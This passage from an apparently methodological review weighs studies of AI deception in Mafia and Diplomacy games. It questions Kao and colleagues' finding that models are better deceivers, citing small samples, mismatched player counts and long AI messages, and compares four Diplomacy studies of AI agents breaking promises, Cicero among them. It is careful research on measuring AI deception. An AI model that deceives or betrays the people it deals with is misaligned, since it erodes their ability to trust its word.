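| Day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
| Day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |

It correctly identified both mafia members in 8.1% of the AI transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues concluded from this that the models were better deceivers. They also describe the result as consistent across days, but the AI mafia were easier to identify on day 4, which few games reached.

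The difference could easily be due to chance. The 111 AI transcripts come from only 35 games, which the detector read several times at different lengths. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the gap of 6.4 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 960 games on each side (both calculated).

Part of the gap also comes from the number of players. The AI games always had ten, while the human games averaged 9.46, and guessing is easier with fewer players. Random guesses would name at least one mafia member 37.8% of the time in the AI games and 40.3% in the human games. Adjusting for chance reduces the gap from 6.4 points to 3.8 (calculated).

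The transcripts also differed greatly in length. The models averaged 269 messages per game and 110 words per message, while the humans averaged 73 messages and six words, so an AI game had nearly 70 times as many words as a human game (calculated). Kao and colleagues doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it was given more days. But extra days also reveal more votes and killings, so they could help even if the length was a problem. Without separate error rates for human and AI writing, it is hard to tell whether the models were better at deceiving or their long messages were just harder to judge.

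Even a larger and better matched version of Kao and colleagues' study wouldn't show who lies more, because it measures how well players deceive, not how often they lie. Kao and colleagues treated everything a mafia member said as a lie because the role is deceptive. A mafia member who said little that was false but escaped notice would count as a better deceiver than one who lied constantly and got caught. The game also assigns the deceptive role, whereas Diplomacy players choose whether to deceive.

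Its method could still be a useful additional measure in Diplomacy. Researchers could give blinded experts the messages from before a betrayal and ask them which player was about to attack. That would show whether humans or AI agents hide their betrayals better, which a lie rate doesn't measure.

### How the Diplomacy studies measure up

The next table compares four Diplomacy studies against these requirements. A dash means a requirement doesn't apply, usually because the study had only human or only AI players. The table leaves out the study by Kramár and colleagues, whose agents made formal contracts instead of writing messages.

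| Requirement | Peskov and colleagues | Bakhtin and colleagues | Wongkamjan and colleagues | Duffy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same measure for humans and AI | Humans only | No | Partly: the detector, but not self-labels | AI only |
| Experts who don't know the author | – | No | Not reported | No |
| Separate detector errors for humans and AI | – | – | No | – |
| Rates per message, commitment and game | Message only | None for lies | Message only | Commitment only |
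| Matched power, position and skill | – | No | No | Same power and opponents for each model |
| Hidden or balanced identity | – | Hidden | Partly: players knew that an AI was present | – |
| Same goals, stakes and instructions | Same for all, with a prize for lying | Partly | Partly: only humans were paid | Same for all models |
| Mistakes separated from betrayal | Yes, through self-labels | Partly, through logged plans | No | No |
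| Number of games | 12 | 40 | 24 | 8 per model |

Wongkamjan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, since theirs is the only one of the four studies to apply the same measure of broken promises to humans and an AI. They already have some of the records a fairer analysis would need, but balancing the powers and matching the players' skill would require new games.

### Would matched games be realistic?

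One objection to this design is that nobody normally plays this way, so a carefully matched study might give accurate results that don't apply to ordinary games. Cicero usually wins, so matching it with equally successful opponents would remove a typical feature of its games. People often play with friends whose trust they will need again, and a chat model's behavior depends on its user's instructions.

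*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on Firestone's distinction between performance, which is how well someone does on a particular test, and competence, which is the underlying ability. The way researchers give a test can hide real competence. Similarly, a rushed person or a model struggling with a text version of the map might break promises that they would keep in a more familiar setting.

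But the right comparison depends on the question. Ordinary games show how often a player can expect Cicero to break its word. If Cicero is more reliable because it is winning, its opponents still benefit. Matched games are needed to test whether Cicero is more honest than a person in the same position, because ordinary ones can't separate honesty from a lack of temptation.

Researchers could run ordinary and matched games with the same players and labels. If Cicero broke fewer promises than humans in ordinary games but as many in matched ones, its winning position would probably explain its apparent honesty. If it broke fewer in both, that explanation would be much weaker. The result might still apply only to Diplomacy, since the models Shi and colleagues tested were much more honest in some games than in others.
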